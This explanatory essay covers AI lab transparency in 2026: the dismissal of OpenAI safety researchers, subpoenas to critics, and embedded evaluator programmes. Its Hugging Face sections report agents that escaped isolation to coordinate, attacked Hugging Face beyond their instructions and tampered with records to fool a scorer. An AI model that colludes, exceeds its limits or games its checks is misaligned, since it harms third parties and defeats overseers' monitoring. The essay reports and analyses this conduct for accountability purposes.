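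Many more insiders had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 staff letter that asked the US government to pace AI development. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories. She guessed that they were 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which would mean the labs employed roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people.

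This count comes with an estimate of how many people could have signed, which the news of one resignation does not. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. The letter was about policy, so the count doesn't show how many signatories expect extinction.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. He had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

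Korbak and OpenAI gave incompatible accounts of why he was fired. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR's evaluators, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the misconduct went beyond sharing it with an outside group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

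The researchers answered some of this in an open letter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they had kept board members and senior executives informed of their outside contacts and that they denied leaking a story about new OpenAI systems that are harder to monitor. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive.

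Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence. SB 53 would probably not protect what they told METR, because METR is not a government body. The law might protect Korbak's internal warnings if he could show that they concerned a danger it covers and caused his dismissal.

Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his description. Whichever side is right, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so the cautious response is to say less to everyone outside the company.

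### Subpoenas to critics

Outside critics have no employer to fear in this way, but they face other pressures. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk in court over its plan to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. They included the Future of Life Institute, a small watchdog called the Midas Project, and Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home while he was having dinner.

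Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding these groups. That was a fair question for the Future of Life Institute, which had taken Musk's money years earlier, but Encode said that he had never funded it.

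Musk's money doesn't explain all of OpenAI's requests. Calvin said the company also wanted Encode's private messages about SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

Even a justified subpoena costs a small group proportionally far more than it costs OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover his organisation because of the subpoena. A group that can't get insurance has a strong reason to criticise companies less, whether or not anyone intended that.

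### Who pays for each side's politics

The largest industry group in American elections, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate groups for state elections.

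Supporters of regulation have raised less, and part of their money also comes from a frontier lab. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. So the election spending is partly a contest between AI companies. It gives legislators who are up for re-election a reason to be careful about what they say, and that reason is unrelated to the evidence on how dangerous AI is.

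Critics who fear extinction also have ties to labs. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest funder of AI safety work. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic.

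These ties give reason to suspect that some critics will go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI. They give less reason to think the critics invented the danger to help Anthropic, because Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Critics who focus on AI's present harms mostly get their funding from other sources. Gebru's research institute, for example, started with grants from general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur.

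### Whose voices reach the news

Most people learn about this dispute through journalists, who choose whom to quote. In 2023 Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from the first five months of that year and found that danger was one of the most common themes. In a Canadian study from the same year, Guillaume Dandurand and colleagues looked at coverage before ChatGPT and argued that established media had relied on enthusiasts from business and research and left critics out.

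The clearest numbers date from 2018, when J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles from British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

The balance may have changed since then. ChatGPT made Hinton and Bengio famous, and Coxon reached an enormous audience without an editor's approval. Counting speakers by employer is also a less reliable guide to what readers hear. In 2018 a quotation from a company was usually good news about AI, but in September 2026 it might have been Amodei calling for a slowdown. A new study would have to record what each speaker claimed as well as who paid them.

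### What outsiders saw after the Hugging Face attack

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site run by OpenAI's critics, OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot". It later published its own report and gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. It also let three outsiders investigate.

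Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. The paper describes what they found and the terms on which they worked. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test scored them.

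OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators worked on the premises for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and the investigators could state whether a removal mattered. They said that none did, apart from the gaps marked in the text.

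METR has set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder. The table compares this with what the investigators had.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small parts missing |
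| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the effects of training were outside the agreed questions |

The original plan gave the investigators only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they revised their findings substantially each time. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by looking for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. Someone who studied only the first set would have seen few agents that used the board and didn't attack anybody. Whoever picks the records can therefore mislead an honest investigator without hiding anything.

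The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents made mistakes that took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What the shared record settled

The investigation answered several questions that a critic and an insider might otherwise have debated. The agents cooperated on a large scale. They had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, so it wasn't an innocent misunderstanding. OpenAI had not built the main model to misbehave for an experiment. But the investigators found no sign that the agents wanted to harm people. Where agents gave reasons for tampering with records of their actions, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not humans.

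After this, even people who thought extinction fanciful, such as Zitron on *The Diary of a CEO*, could accept the facts and argue about who was to blame. But the investigators did not examine some of the questions that matter most for forecasting, such as whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to repair them.

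One of these gaps bears on the dispute between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. If that training explains why hundreds of agents joined the attack, changing it might prevent a repeat, but the danger is harder to remove if they joined for some more general reason. OpenAI probably has the data needed to find out which explanation is right.

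ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet had the chance to answer this accusation at trial. The lawsuit may produce more evidence about the wider pattern, because a court can force a company to hand over documents that it would not show to a guest.

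Investigators with the same record can also draw conclusions that go beyond it. One of the three wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. The findings fairly easily support calling it a major warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast about future systems, which the writer presented as a personal view.

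### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, to give outsiders this kind of access all the time instead of for six days after a disaster. Altman promised to match the pledge, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month six companies signed the White House accord, which committed them to less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the accord's commitment to "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

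In each case the company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm that it would pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess, and Accenture does not meet that condition.

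Anthropic's later arrangement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't block what METR publishes, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must not own shares in the company or take its funding. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need its permission to publish.

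OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators. The last four rows of the table draw on thezvi's account of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | May have to remove customer data, legal advice and model architecture from its reports |
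| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Restricted access to staff; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
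| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, its staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantial conversation. They can't publish something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may report that the company refused to confirm something.

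The rule on confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and gossip is poor evidence. But an employee who has seen a manager ignore a failed test would have to tell OpenAI that she wanted to discuss it, weeks after the company dismissed three of her colleagues over contacts with outsiders.

### Whether the companies kept their word

Anthropic had largely kept its promise by December 2026, at least with METR, although METR has yet to show that it can publish something damaging. OpenAI had brought evaluators in but had not given them the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. None was checking whether OpenAI follows its own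 safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could approve members of the evaluators' teams and set different terms for each. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI, and the terms it cited are public. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also calls the work a pilot, and a longer assessment may follow in 2027.

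Altman had promised employee-like access, not a pilot, though a pilot is a sensible way to begin. Balesni recalled hearing evaluators negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why anyone was still negotiating after that promise.

Funding is the other weakness in both companies' programmes. Evaluators who take no fee stay independent of the lab's finances but need donors, who are few. Those who charge a fee depend on a client that may not hire them again. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's invitation. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. Under the regulator Branch proposes, AI companies couldn't either.

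Even with the same full access as employees, evaluators could not be certain of their judgements, and they would sometimes be as unsure as the employees are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results beyond the particular settings of the test.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of a safeguard help people who want to defeat it, and some results, such as those from pathogen tests, could be dangerous to publish. Foreign governments and rivals would like to know how the best models work. Labs also owe their customers privacy. The best argument for keeping evaluators out of Slack is that staff may stop writing frankly to one another if they expect outsiders to read every message.

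Most of these are reasons not to publish something, but they are much weaker reasons not to show it to a few trusted people on a company laptop. METR's researchers at Anthropic can examine sensitive material and publish a conclusion without the dangerous details. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers have worked under similar rules for decades. The delay is harmless if it has a fixed end, but without one a company could postpone bad news until after a model's release.

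Secrecy can prevent even government experts from checking a claim. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all the safeguards on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. That test would not have required making the attack method public.

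Trade secrets are harder to deal with when the secret is the evidence of danger. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave out part of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, because OpenAI considered it intellectual property. Korbak warned about new designs that make an agent's reasoning harder to monitor. A rival could learn something valuable from a description of such a design, but a legislator who doesn't know it exists can't ask whether the company should use it. An evaluator could tell her how much less reliable monitoring had become, without explaining the design, if the company had agreed beforehand to let the evaluator disclose that conclusion.
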